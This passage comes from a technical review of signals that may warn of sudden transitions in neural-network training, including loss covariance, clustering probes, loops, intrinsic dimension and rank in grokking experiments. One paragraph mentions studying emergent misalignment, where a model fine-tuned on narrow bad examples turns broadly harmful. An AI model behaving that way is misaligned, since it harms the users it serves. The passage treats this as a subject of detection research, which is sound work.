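None of these pictures matches a training run exactly. The theory of critical slowing down assumes the system has settled around a resting point while something slowly reshapes the landscape. In a run with fixed settings, the landscape stays the same, and k can change only if the network moves to a different part of it.

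### The covariance of losses

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, look for the warning in the losses on individual examples. At regular intervals during training, a program records the loss ℓ on each of n probe examples and keeps the most recent readings in a sliding window. It then computes the covariance for every pair of examples,

C_ij = average over the window of (ℓ_i − mean of ℓ_i)(ℓ_j − mean of ℓ_j).

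The resulting table is called the two-datapoint reduced density matrix, after a tool from quantum chemistry. It contains no activations, so evidence for it doesn't show that the shape of a representation changes early. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) defines a similar covariance for a finished model, using weights sampled near the trained solution instead of those from successive training steps.

The reasoning is that a new skill affects many examples at once. When the network begins to move along a direction in weight space that affects them all, their losses should start to fluctuate together, possibly before any falls much. Two numbers computed from the eigenvalues of C measure this: the spectral heat capacity, which is the variance of the eigenvalues, and the participation ratio, defined earlier for activations and applied here to the losses.

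Suppose there are four probe examples and each loss has a variance of 1. If the losses fluctuate independently, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The heat capacity rises to 2.43 and the participation ratio falls to 1.17. The two are not independent signals, since

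heat capacity = (average eigenvalue)² × (n / participation ratio − 1),

and the average eigenvalue is just the average variance of the losses. The heat capacity can therefore rise because the losses move together more, or because they all fluctuate more.

Critical slowing down affects C through the weights. If the pull along one direction falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance of the weights along it grows tenfold and, to a first approximation, so does that direction's contribution to C. Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions for this reason, so their proof covers the kind of change that has warning signs anyway. For sudden turns onto a new direction, the argument is more intuitive. The optimizer must start moving along the direction before it has moved far enough for the skill to work. Hennick and Corlouer observed this sequence in deep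 linear networks.

They tested the method on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that contribute to in-context learning by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples. In each setting they reproduced a known transition, located it directly, and compared its timing with the spike in heat capacity. Heat capacity served as an early signal in essentially all of the settings without tuning.

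That breadth is encouraging, since a toy linear network and a language model learning harmful behaviour have little in common. But runs chosen because they contain a transition cannot show how often a signal raises false alarms. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reports both a false-alarm rate and lead time, though for a different signal.

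False alarms are possible because ordinary learning also makes losses move together. If four losses fall steadily together over a window, with no noise, C has one non-zero eigenvalue and the participation ratio is 1, its lowest value. A skill that the network learns slowly over the whole run could produce the same pattern. Subtracting the trend from each loss would help, but might also remove the start of a real transition.

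The length of the window also affects the heat capacity. With 100 probe examples and 20 readings, at least 81 of the 100 eigenvalues are zero, so the heat capacity is above zero even if the losses are independent. A longer window reduces this problem but responds more slowly. The readings must also be close together. If a program takes one every 1,000 steps, 20 readings span 19,000 steps, which is longer than many grokking delays. For the language model and probe set in the earlier estimate, one reading every 10 steps would add about 0.85 per cent to the training computation. That is practical during training, but researchers cannot take such frequent readings afterwards from widely spaced checkpoints.

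*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) develops another theory of training transitions from a sliding window, but its window contains the weight update from each step. This theory doesn't use activations either.

### A clustering probe on the activations

*Feature Lottery?* is closer to the subject because it starts from the activations. Yang attaches a probe that fits K round clusters of equal width to the cloud of activations. The probe learns the cluster centres and a shared precision β, which is one divided by the clusters' variance. Nothing it learns feeds back into the network.

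When β is low, the clusters are so wide that the probe does best by putting all its centres at the mean of the cloud. If the centres move apart along the cloud's widest direction, the curvature of the probe's loss is

(β/K)(1 − βλ_max),

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the activations. The curvature reaches zero at the critical precision

β_c = 1/λ_max,

and above it the centres move apart. For the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, β_c is 0.25. This is a continuous transition of the kind that comes with critical slowing down, except that the probe slows down, not the network. Yang treats the crossing as the moment when the representation first allows a division into clusters that match the classes in the data, and proposes the ratio β/β_c as an indicator that needs no labels.

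Yang proves that β and β_c must cross at some point in training, but this follows almost directly from the assumptions. Yang assumes that β eventually stops falling and stays above some positive level, that β_c doesn't rise on average, and that β_c ends up below that same level. If β also starts below β_c, the two have to cross. The proof does not connect the crossing to any change in the network's behaviour.

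The crossing may not require clusters. While the centres coincide, the precision β that best fits the cloud is one divided by the average eigenvalue. Unless the cloud is equally wide in every direction, the average is smaller than the largest eigenvalue, so the best-fitting β is above β_c. In the example, the average is 1.6, which gives β = 0.625, well above β_c = 0.25. A single stretched cloud would therefore make the centres separate once the probe had time to fit its width.

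Yang's grokking experiments fit that reading. In all 15 runs, β crossed β_c between steps 34 and 60. In the standard set-up it crossed at about step 37, more than 8,800 steps before the network generalized. But it also crossed at about step 36 in three of the 15 runs that had no weight decay and had not generalized when they ended at step 50,000. They might have generalized eventually, since runs with weight decay of 0.1 took about 147,000 steps. The three ended with a higher β/β_c than the average for any set-up that grokked, so a high ratio doesn't mean that generalization is near.

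In Yang's interpretation, the crossing makes grokking possible, and weight decay then determines how long it is delayed. Across six strengths of weight decay, the delay was roughly proportional to the strength raised to the power −1.23, falling from about 147,000 steps at 0.1 to 8,900 at 1.0. Yang concludes that the ratio and the weight decay together can forecast the transition as early as step 100. But a developer chooses the weight decay before training starts, and β crossed β_c in every run, so the forecast would be the same without the activations. The scatter of activations within each class, relative to the distance between classes, did change sharply at the transition. But measuring it requires labels, and it fell at about the same time as test accuracy rose.

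In language models, the crossing may happen before anyone can observe it. In layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the largest eigenvalue is about 380 times the average, so a new probe starts above the critical point. Yang instead studied the training of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into separate features, while the language model stayed fixed. Features that responded most consistently to one part of speech after 5 per cent of the autoencoder's training also tended to do so at the end. The top tenth reached an average purity of 0.82, against 0.47 for the bottom tenth. This early sorting, the "lottery" of the title, concerns which features become easy to interpret rather than when a language model gains an ability.

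The best evidence for using the ratio as an alarm comes from image networks that learn without labels. When Yang removed a safeguard against collapse, the ratio diverged from that of a healthy run at epoch 2, and the measured quality of the image clusters diverged at epoch 10. Final quality was about 25 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in the healthy run. When Yang used smaller batches instead, the ratio also diverged at epoch 2, but quality ended up higher, at about 70 per cent. So an early change in the ratio did not indicate whether quality would end up better or worse. Yang ran one seed per condition and set the alarm levels afterwards, and notes that the lead times need proper testing.

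### What the probe inputs leave out

Any signal measured on a probe set can miss a change that affects only other inputs. For losses, the formula for covariance makes this precise. Let g_i be the rate at which the loss on example i changes as the weights move along some direction. Fluctuations of variance v along that direction contribute approximately

g_i × g_j × v

to C_ij. If g_i is zero for every probe example, the contribution is zero however large v becomes. Hennick and Corlouer's guarantee therefore holds only for changes that affect the losses on the probe set.

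Summaries of activations can miss a change in the same way. If a new ability leaves the activations on the probe inputs unchanged, their loops, dimension and rank stay the same too. Even if the ability changes the activations on a few probe inputs, the effect may be too small to notice. When a fraction p of the inputs shifts by a distance D in a new direction, the shift adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance. That is 0.25D² if 1,000 of 2,000 inputs shift, but only about 0.005D² if 10 do, about a fiftieth as much.

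In modular addition this hardly matters, because a probe set can include every possible sum. A language model has no comparable list of inputs, so a developer has to decide which abilities to watch for. That weakens one attraction of these summaries, that nobody would need to guess which ability was coming. A broad probe set reduces the guesswork but dilutes the signal from any one ability. Summarizing the embedding matrix doesn't require choosing inputs, but it shows only how the network represents single tokens.

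The choice of quantity to monitor matters as much as the choice of inputs. In four grokking runs, Wang and colleagues found that the same method raised an alarm every time when applied to the probabilities given to correct answers, but never when applied to hidden activations. They attribute the difference to the method being designed for single numbers, so the result does not show that the activations lacked the information needed for a warning.

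### What follows for loops, dimension and rank

Neither theory implies that loops, dimension or rank must change before behaviour does. Hennick and Corlouer's result concerns how losses vary over time, while these summaries describe how activations vary across inputs at one checkpoint. The participation ratio appears in both, but it counts independent patterns of fluctuation during training for losses and directions of variation for activations, so one could fall while the other rises.

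Yang's critical precision comes from the activations, but it depends only on the largest eigenvalue. A cloud with eigenvalues 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 has the same critical precision as one with 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, though their effective ranks are 5 and 1. Clouds with the same critical precision can also differ in their loops and intrinsic dimension. A circle of radius 1 and a filled disc of radius 1.41 both have a variance of 0.5 in each direction, so both have a critical precision of 2. But the circle has a large loop and dimension 1, while the disc has no large loop and dimension 2.

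Critical slowing down predicts that any summary that responds to the weakening direction will fluctuate differently before the change. The effective rank, for example, could hover around 40 while its swings grow larger and take longer to die away. To test this, researchers would have to measure it at closely spaced steps and track its variance and autocorrelation, because a plot of its level at widely spaced checkpoints could look flat even if the warning were there.

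## Loops and intrinsic dimension in grokking experiments

Published grokking experiments track the value of a geometric or topological summary, but not its fluctuations. Several report a large, repeatable change in loops or intrinsic dimension when a network generalizes. Whether this change could serve as a warning depends on when it occurs and whether it would appear outside modular arithmetic.

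### Why modular addition produces a loop

When the numbers modulo 97 are placed on a circle, adding 1 is the same rotation everywhere, including the step from 96 back to 0, which would be a special case on a line. At frequency f, the number a sits fa/97 full turns from the start, so consecutive numbers can be far apart. At frequency 40, for example, 50 and 51 are nearly opposite each other. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) counts (p − 1)/2 such circles for a prime modulus p, or 48 for modulus 97, and treats the embeddings as a sum of several of them. Early in training, most frequencies shrink quickly towards zero and a few survive. A frequency that starts out strong is more likely to survive, but not certain to.

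The non-zero numbers modulo 97 also form a circle under multiplication, but in a different order than under addition. The powers of 5 pass through all 96 of them before returning to 1, so multiplying by 5 moves one step around the circle.

Persistent homology would easily find a single circle. If 197 numbers are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the loop has a persistence of 1.71. Several circles would be harder to detect. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, and if all five were equally strong, two numbers would be close together only if they were close on every circle. The 197 numbers would then be scattered over a five-dimensional surface, with fewer than three per direction (197^(1/5) ≈ 2.9). Three points cannot make a loop, because their triangle fills in as soon as its last edge appears. A network could therefore add perfectly without any long-lived loop in its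 embeddings. If one frequency is much stronger than the others, its loop stays visible, but with a persistence below 1.71.

Most classification tasks have no cyclic order. According to the theory of neural collapse, a network that trains for long enough tends to place K classes at equal distances from one another, which takes K − 1 dimensions. Equidistant points have no loops, since every edge and triangle appears at the same scale. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) explain in *Beyond Neural Collapse* why modular addition produces a circle instead. Equal spacing improves the loss by at most a constant compared with a circle, but the circle avoids a weight decay penalty that grows in proportion to K. The circle therefore becomes the better solution once weight decay exceeds a threshold of order 1/K. For modulus 97, the network then needs two dimensions instead of 96. This argument relies on the task's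 cyclic structure, so it gives no reason to expect a loop in tasks without that structure.

### Loops appear when the network generalizes

Tang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and feed-forward networks (MLPs) with three hidden layers on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197. The training sets contained 20, 25 or 30 per cent of all pairs. They ran five seeds per setting, for a total of 90 runs, each lasting 60,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500. They looked for loops mainly in the embedding matrix.

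In the transformers with modulus 197, test accuracy rose between steps 15,000 and 20,000 when the network was trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, and between steps 35,000 and 45,000 when it was trained on 20 per cent. Maximum H1 persistence stayed at about 0.08 until test accuracy rose, then climbed to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network generalized. Total H1 persistence went from about 20 to between 30 and 50. In the MLPs, the maximum rose from 0.08 to around 0.3 in the embedding matrix and reached 0.4 to 0.5 in the third hidden layer. The maximum rose in the same way with the other two moduli. A change this large would be easy to detect, but the maximum is flat throughout the plateau, so it can't be used to predict how much longer the plateau will last.

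In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in a much deeper network, a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. Its longest-lived loop was negligible before grokking and grew abruptly at the transition. Points can form a loop in any order, so they also checked what the loop represented. Each number's angle on the loop matched its place in the cycle almost perfectly, and combining the positions of two numbers gave the position of their sum.

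Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels to separate generalization from the effects of long training. Transformers with up to 10 per cent of labels shuffled still grokked, and the maximum H1 persistence of their embeddings tracked test accuracy, with average rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.80. At 20 per cent, the networks memorized the training set but did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the correlation dropped to 0.08. This low correlation is weak evidence that persistence reflects generalization, because there was little change in test accuracy to track. The persistence curves are more convincing, because the jump in persistence shrinks as more labels are shuffled.

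In the MLPs, the correlation persisted under more label noise. With half the labels shuffled, the maximum in the two deepest hidden layers still had correlations of 0.50 and 0.56 with test accuracy. The correlation disappeared when all the labels were shuffled. Tang and colleagues do not report how often the runs that failed to generalize would have crossed a fixed alarm level.

Loops were much less informative on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Tang and colleagues followed an earlier study of grokking on images and varied the size of the starting weights. The maximum rose slowly and noisily, while the total peaked between steps 25,000 and 50,000 and then declined. No single loop stood out, which is unsurprising because the shapes of the ten digits have no cyclic order. But test accuracy also rose gradually, so the experiment doesn't show how loops behave when a network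 suddenly learns a task without cycles.

### Accuracy moves first or at the same time

To compare timing, Tang and colleagues calculated how much test accuracy and each topological measure changed between consecutive checkpoints, then shifted one series against the other until the changes matched best. By this estimate, the topology changed about 1,000 steps after accuracy in the transformers and at almost the same time in the MLPs.

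The lag of 1,000 steps is only two checkpoints, so its exact size is uncertain. To show it, Tang and colleagues plot total H0 persistence, which describes clusters rather than loops. This equals the length of the shortest set of links joining all the points, so it falls as points move closer to their neighbours. The method mostly matches the steepest parts of the curves, so it does not rule out a slow early start. However, maximum H1 persistence shows no such start, as it stayed near its baseline until the network generalized. A lead of less than 500 steps could have gone unnoticed, but 500 steps take only four or five seconds in networks this small.

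Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, found that the circular mechanism grew for 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. Both results can be true if memorization hides the circle. Suppose the numbers lie on a circle of radius 1, and memorization moves each one by a random offset of length s in directions unrelated to the circle. In a space with many dimensions, random offsets are nearly perpendicular to one another, so every squared distance grows by about the same amount:

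new distance² = old distance² + 2s².

The edges appear in the same order as before, so the loop survives, but its birth and death move closer together. If b and d are the birth and death without offsets, and the cloud is rescaled so that each point is at distance 1 from the centre, the persistence is

(√(d² + 2s²) − √(b² + 2s²)) / √(1 + s²).

For 197 points, b = 0.03 and d = 1.74. The persistence is 1.71 without offsets, 0.58 when s = 1 and 0.11 when s = 3, although the circle has the same radius each time before rescaling. A measure that isolates the right frequencies can detect the circle early. Persistent homology uses the distances in all directions, so the loop may stand out only once weight decay has removed most of the memorized part, which is also when test accuracy rises. Tang and colleagues also say that the loop becomes apparent only after the representation has been compressed.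 But even measures based on frequencies may give little warning. In a run they examined in detail, accuracy from the dominant frequencies alone closely followed ordinary test accuracy.

The choice of layer may also matter. Tan and colleagues argue that the weights of the last layer organize before the embeddings do. The gradient on the hidden activations is a combination of the last layer's weight vectors, one for each possible answer. Once those vectors lie in a plane, the gradient can push the activations only within that plane, while weight decay shrinks whatever lies outside it. If they are right, a loop should appear in the last layer's weights before the embedding matrix, and those weights would be the better place to look for a warning. Their account also has the embeddings line up before generalization becomes perfect, so it explains why the embeddings would lag behind the last layer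 better than why they would lag behind test accuracy.

### Total persistence can also fall

Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, found what looks like the opposite effect. Most of their experiments concern images and text with wrong labels, but they also trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 and 113, with three seeds for each combination. They measured total H1 persistence in the activations for 300 test examples. This total fell between the plateau and the period after grokking in ten of the twelve runs. The change averaged −35.2 and ranged from −90.1 to +4.5. Both exceptions had modulus 113. An alarm triggered by a rise in the total would have missed most of these transitions.

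Sun and colleagues averaged the total over all checkpoints where the network had fitted its training data but scored below 50 per cent on the test, and again over those where it scored at least 90 per cent. Comparing these two averages doesn't show whether the total began to fall before, during or after the jump in accuracy.

The experiments differ from Tang and colleagues' in whether they use the longest loop or the total, embeddings or activations, and normalized or raw distances. Tang and colleagues also measured hidden layers, which helps separate the effects of these differences. The table gives their average rank correlations between H1 persistence and test accuracy in runs with correct labels. They normalized all their point clouds.

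| | Transformer, maximum | Transformer, total | MLP, maximum | MLP, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | +0.77 | +0.60 | +0.49 | −0.36 |
| Layer 1 | +0.49 | +0.33 | +0.56 | −0.68 |
| Layer 2 | −0.23 | +0.80 | +0.79 | −0.69 |
| Layer 3 | no such layer | no such layer | +0.76 | −0.72 |

In the MLPs, the maximum rose with accuracy while the total fell. At modulus 149, for example, the total in the third hidden layer dropped from about 15 to between 8 and 10 as the longest loop grew. This can happen when many short loops vanish while a few long ones grow. The results for the MLP embeddings are less reliable because they varied widely between seeds, and their total rose sharply at modulus 197. So the choice between maximum and total can reverse the result even within one cloud. But Sun and colleagues used transformers, and in Tang and colleagues' transformers the total rose with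 accuracy in every layer.

Using activations instead of embeddings can remove a loop. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied networks that add modulo 59. For each frequency, the embeddings form a circle. The researchers plotted the inputs to the first layer of neurons after the embeddings, or after attention in transformers, for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Transformers and networks that add the two embeddings produced a filled disc, which has no loop. Networks that place the two embeddings side by side produced the surface of a doughnut, which has two loops. Adding two points on a circle can give any point in a disc twice as wide, while placing them side by side preserves both angles.

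Tang and colleagues' results fit this pattern fairly well. Their MLPs place the embeddings side by side, and the longest loop in the deeper hidden layers followed accuracy closely, but the longest loop in the last layer of their transformers did not.

Activations can also lose short loops when inputs with the same answer converge. A random sample of 300 sums modulo 97 contains about 93 different answers, so perfect convergence would leave about 93 distinct points. The embedding matrix always has one point per number, so it can't lose points this way. But if convergence were the whole explanation, the total should also have fallen in the last layer of Tang and colleagues' transformers, and it rose there.

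The fall in total persistence is therefore most likely an effect of scale. Sun and colleagues used raw distances in their grokking runs, so weight decay could have lowered the total just by shrinking the activations. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that the fall remains after normalization. In their image experiments, the average size of the activations predicted the amount of label noise slightly better than raw persistence did (average R² of 0.936 versus 0.908), so much of what raw persistence measured there may have been activation size.

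Normalization also affected timing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, networks trained on wrong labels at first had lower persistence than networks trained on correct ones, but later overtook them. Sun and colleagues found that this crossing came at epoch 30 with raw distances and at epoch 20 after normalization. On MNIST, two of the normalizations they tried eliminated the crossing. An apparent lead or lag of ten epochs could therefore come from the choice of scale alone.

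The small sample is a less likely cause. Across 433 comparisons, totals from 300 points ranked the networks almost exactly as totals from 2,000 points did, with a rank correlation of 0.973. The best test would be to recompute the twelve grokking runs with normalized activations and record the longest loop as well as the total. Sun and colleagues tried replacing persistence with the participation ratio. The correlation between the two was 0.83 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.002 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, so a rank measure can't generally replace loop persistence.

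### Local dimension drops as accuracy rises

Intrinsic dimension has given more consistent results. For *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 197, using 10 to 50 per cent of the pairs and five seeds per setting. They measured the mean local dimension of the last layer's activations on the training data. This dimension rose during the first few thousand steps in every setting, then dropped markedly in the runs that generalized. With 10 or 15 per cent of the pairs, the networks had not generalized by step 60,000, and the dimension stayed mostly flat after its initial rise. Training accuracy was close to perfect in all the settings, so it did not show which networks had generalized.

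Ruppik and colleagues write in their introduction that the dimension anticipates grokking, but their curves do not show it moving first. As they describe them, the drop coincides with the start of the rise in validation accuracy, both on average and for individual seeds. Tang and colleagues found the same with test data and all three moduli. The mean local dimension of their transformers climbed to between 20 and 25 during memorization, then fell to about 5 as the networks grokked. Local dimension is therefore a coincident signal. (Effective rank is a different measure of compression, and its timing has to be established separately.)

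A signal that changes at the same time as generalization begins, and that needs only training data, can show that a network has begun to generalize when no labelled test set is available. With a labelled test set, accuracy gives the same information at the same time. The ten runs with little training data serve as negative cases. The averages for those settings show no drop, which is encouraging, but Ruppik and colleagues did not fix an alarm level in advance. A developer could also have guessed from the amount of data alone that those runs would generalize poorly.

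Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) linked intrinsic dimension to grokking in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*. They trained 16 small transformers on division modulo 97, varying the amount of data and the weight decay, and applied the global form of TwoNN to the last layer. The dimension dropped as validation accuracy rose, and it followed the same trend on training data. Its lowest value averaged 8.53 in the runs that grokked and 16.16 in those that still had low validation accuracy after 40,000 steps.

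In some of these runs, when training data were scarce and grokking came late, the dimension jumped briefly as the network began to grok, then fell below its earlier plateau. This peak is the nearest thing to a precursor in any of these experiments, but it would be hard to use as a warning. It appeared only in some runs, and only once grokking was starting. Until the dimension began to fall, the peak would also look like an ordinary rise, which Ruppik and colleagues associate with memorization. Brown and colleagues suggest that the peak marks an escape from a local minimum of the loss, but they did not test this.

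A falling dimension doesn't always mean better generalization either. Brown and colleagues also trained image networks with increasing amounts of weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Stronger regularization lowered the dimension of the last layer. Beyond a certain strength, validation accuracy got worse while the dimension kept falling, even though the networks still fitted their training data almost perfectly. They compared finished networks, so their results don't show how the dimension would change within one run. But the results suggest that increasing weight decay partway through training could lower the dimension without improving generalization.

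### Local dimension during fine-tuning

Ruppik and colleagues also measured local dimension while fine-tuning language models. Performance changed gradually, so these experiments show whether the dimension follows progress, but not whether it changes before a sudden jump.

One model learned to track what a user had asked for during a conversation. Its validation loss was lowest after about 7,500 batches, which would normally be a reason to stop training. But the local dimension was still falling, and the model's accuracy at tracking requests was still rising. Both levelled off at around 25,000 batches. The dimension was a better guide to when to stop training than the validation loss, and it needed no labels, but a developer who already measured accuracy on labelled conversations would have learned little from the dimension.

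The other case was a model built on BERT, an older language model, and trained to recognize emotions. Its local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose slowly to about 8. The validation loss also rose after the first epoch, which is a sign of overfitting. A classification score weighted towards the more common emotions declined from the end of the second epoch, while one that counts all emotions equally improved until about the third. The dimension began rising before the weighted score began falling, but at the same measurement as the validation loss. With only one measurement per epoch, we cannot tell whether the dimension or the loss began rising first.

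A developer's choice of probe set can determine whether local dimension falls, rises or barely changes after fine-tuning. Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations between people, and compared its local dimensions with those of the original model. The mean was 1.19 standard deviations lower on MultiWOZ conversations outside the training set, but differed by 0.1 standard deviations or less on Reddit comments and Wikipedia text. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the dimension fell on Wikipedia but rose on Reddit comments and MultiWOZ.

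## Whether rank falls before or after grokking

Local dimension falls as test accuracy rises, but two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about when rank falls. Kazanskii found that the participation ratio of a network's activations halved after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, while grokking came only after 250,000 to 500,000 steps. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the effective rank of the embedding matrix was still high when networks generalized and took at least another 10,000 steps to settle. Kazanskii's result suggests that a fall in rank could warn of grokking very early, but Truong's suggests that it would come too late.

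### How each study defines collapse

Both researchers trained MLPs on modular addition, but they measured different things. Kazanskii computed the participation ratio from the activations of the deepest hidden layer, and dated collapse to the first step at which the ratio had fallen to half its starting value. Truong computed effective rank from the squared singular values of the embedding matrix, and looked for the step at which it had moved 90 per cent of the way from its value at grokking to its final value. Truong's search for that step begins at grokking, so the lag cannot be negative by definition, and only its length is a finding.

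| | Kazanskii | Truong |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Activations of the deepest hidden layer | Embedding matrix |
| Measure | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
| Collapse | Ratio falls below half its value at step 0 | Rank completes 90 per cent of its fall after grokking |
| Grokking | Test accuracy stays above 99.9 per cent for 100 steps | Median test accuracy reaches 90 per cent |
| Main result for addition | Collapse at step 19,100, grokking at 283,400 (averages) | Compression 18,000 steps after grokking (median) |

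Both results could come from a single curve. Suppose the rank in an invented run goes like this:

| Step | 0 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 105,000 | 125,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 60 | 29 | 25 | 14 | 7.5 | 6 |

Test accuracy passes 90 per cent at step 100,000 and 99.9 per cent at step 104,000. By Kazanskii's rule, the rank collapses when it first falls below 30, at step 20,000, which is 84,000 steps before grokking. By Truong's rule, the rank still has 19 left to lose at grokking and finishes compressing 25,000 steps later, when it falls below 7.9. The rank falls most steeply between steps 100,000 and 105,000, so the two events would coincide if the collapse were defined as the steepest fall.

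Kazanskii's description of the real curves suggests two falls of this kind. The participation ratio in the deeper layers stayed high for most of training, then dropped sharply near the grokking transition. This is hard to reconcile with a halving in the first 7 per cent of the run, unless the ratio fell early from its random starting value and then levelled off. The lead of more than 260,000 steps would then be the time between the early fall and grokking, while the sharp drop that looks most like a warning happened at about the same time as grokking.

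The embedding matrix could not have behaved the same way in both networks, because Kazanskii gave each number only 8 coordinates, which capped the matrix's rank at 8. Truong's network gave each number 128, and in the settings that grokked fastest, the effective rank fell from about 50 at grokking to about 7 afterward. Across the settings that compressed, the rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value. In one setting, the network only partly generalized and its rank stayed near 42. Its rank was 46 when test accuracy rose, compared with 48 for a network that later compressed to 12, so measuring rank at the transition could not have told the two apart.

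The lag also depends on how much of the fall must occur before compression counts as complete. For addition, the median lag is 18,000 steps with a threshold of 90 per cent, 11,500 with 80 per cent and 24,750 with 95 per cent.

### Where other studies place the fall

Truong presents the lag as a correction to Yunis and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that low-rank weights appear at the same time as grokking. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that the drop in validation loss during grokking coincides with low-rank solutions in all the weight matrices at once, in image classification as well as modular arithmetic. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Truong dates the end of the fall in rank, which could begin at the transition and still take 18,000 steps to finish.

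In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) dated the fall in effective rank by its steepest point. Their one-layer transformers memorized the training sums within 250 steps and reached 95 per cent test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000, depending on the run. The effective rank of the matrix that feeds the transformer's MLP block fell fastest about 900 steps later, whether grokking came early or late. On a plot of the whole run, the two events would appear to coincide. Mehendale and Chopra chose the measure using 15 seeds and then repeated the test on 15 new ones, which few studies of grokking do, to guard against choosing a measure that fit only the runs they had already seen.

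An earlier paper with Truong as first author put the fall before grokking. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracked the normalized spectral entropy of a transformer's last hidden layer, which is

ln(effective rank) / ln(number of coordinates).

In all ten runs on addition, the entropy began to fall rapidly before test accuracy reached 99 per cent. The average lead was 1,020 steps, which is short given that grokking came at step 14,360 on average. It may be shorter still in practice, because 99 per cent marks the end of the rise in accuracy, and that rise could have begun before the entropy fell. On a different task, combining permutations of five objects, the same rule detected a fall before grokking in only five of ten runs. The researchers attribute this to the rule's 1,000-step detection window, which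 is long for networks that grokked after about 4,400 steps.

They also describe an entropy of 0.609 as a critical threshold. In a layer with 128 coordinates, this is an effective rank of about 19. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so at least one network generalized while its entropy was still above the threshold.

The order may differ between tasks too. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) covers transformers trained on bracket matching and on translating simple commands into actions. Under weight decay, one direction came to dominate the attention weights, but the gap between the two largest singular values was still small at grokking and kept growing long afterwards. The paper treats this as a consequence of grokking and notes that the reverse order is expected for modular arithmetic.

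### Whether the early fall can time anything

In the four baseline runs that grokked, Kazanskii dated collapse to step 19,100 on average (standard deviation 2,000) and grokking to step 283,400 (standard deviation 33,500). Collapse therefore came about 264,000 steps earlier on average, but this lead varied slightly more than the grokking step itself, with a standard deviation of 33,800. If the timing of collapse helped to predict when grokking would happen, the lead would have varied less. Four runs are few, but in these a developer who ignored the activations and guessed the average grokking step would have done just as well as one who added the average lead to the collapse step.

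The early fall in rank might still show whether a network will generalize at all. Testing this requires collapse times from networks that never generalized. Kazanskii's fifth baseline run had not grokked after 500,000 steps, and Kazanskii leaves it out of the comparison of collapse and grokking times. Ten narrower MLPs and five MLPs without weight decay also failed to grok in that time. Kazanskii gives no collapse times for any of these networks, although these data would help considerably in answering the question.

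One published run suggests that a fall in entropy may be an unreliable warning of grokking. Truong and colleagues trained an MLP on addition modulo 41, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below their threshold of 0.609. Its test accuracy was still near zero when training stopped at step 80,000. They conclude that a fall in entropy is necessary for generalization but not sufficient, and suggest that MLPs are poorly suited to learning the circular features the task needs. That explanation is doubtful, because MLPs grok in several other studies. The network may have needed more training, since Kazanskii's MLP took more than 250,000 steps to grok. Even so, an alarm set at the threshold would have gone off in a run that ended without grokking.

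The size of the fall in weight rank looks more informative. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, effective rank dropped by about 60 per cent in networks that grokked and by 15 to 23 per cent in seven that only memorized. But most of the drop in the networks that grokked came after test accuracy had risen, so it confirms a transition rather than warning of one. Six of the seven memorizing networks had weaker weight decay, which could by itself explain part of the difference.

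The same problem affects *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), which examines weight updates instead of activations. A gap between the singular values of recent updates shrank at least fifteenfold in all 12 runs that grokked, and shrank by a comparable amount in only one of the 24 that didn't. That is a low false-alarm rate, but 18 of the 24 had no weight decay, so they differed from the grokking runs in more than the outcome. Among the six that had weight decay and still didn't grok, there was one false alarm.

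### What happens when researchers force the rank down

If compression causes generalization, forcing it should bring grokking forward. Kazanskii tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss. For a chosen number of directions k, the penalty is proportional to the variance outside the k widest directions,

λ_(k+1) + λ_(k+2) + ... + λ_d.

With the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and k = 2, this sum is 3. The penalty started at step 2,000 and reached full strength over a few hundred steps. It cut the average grokking time on modular addition from about 362,000 steps to about 7,000. The baseline average includes the run that never grokked as 500,000 steps, so it understates the true delay. With the best settings, grokking came about 39 times sooner on division and about 23 times sooner on the permutation task. Transformers grokked much sooner even without the penalty, and it sped them up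 by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.

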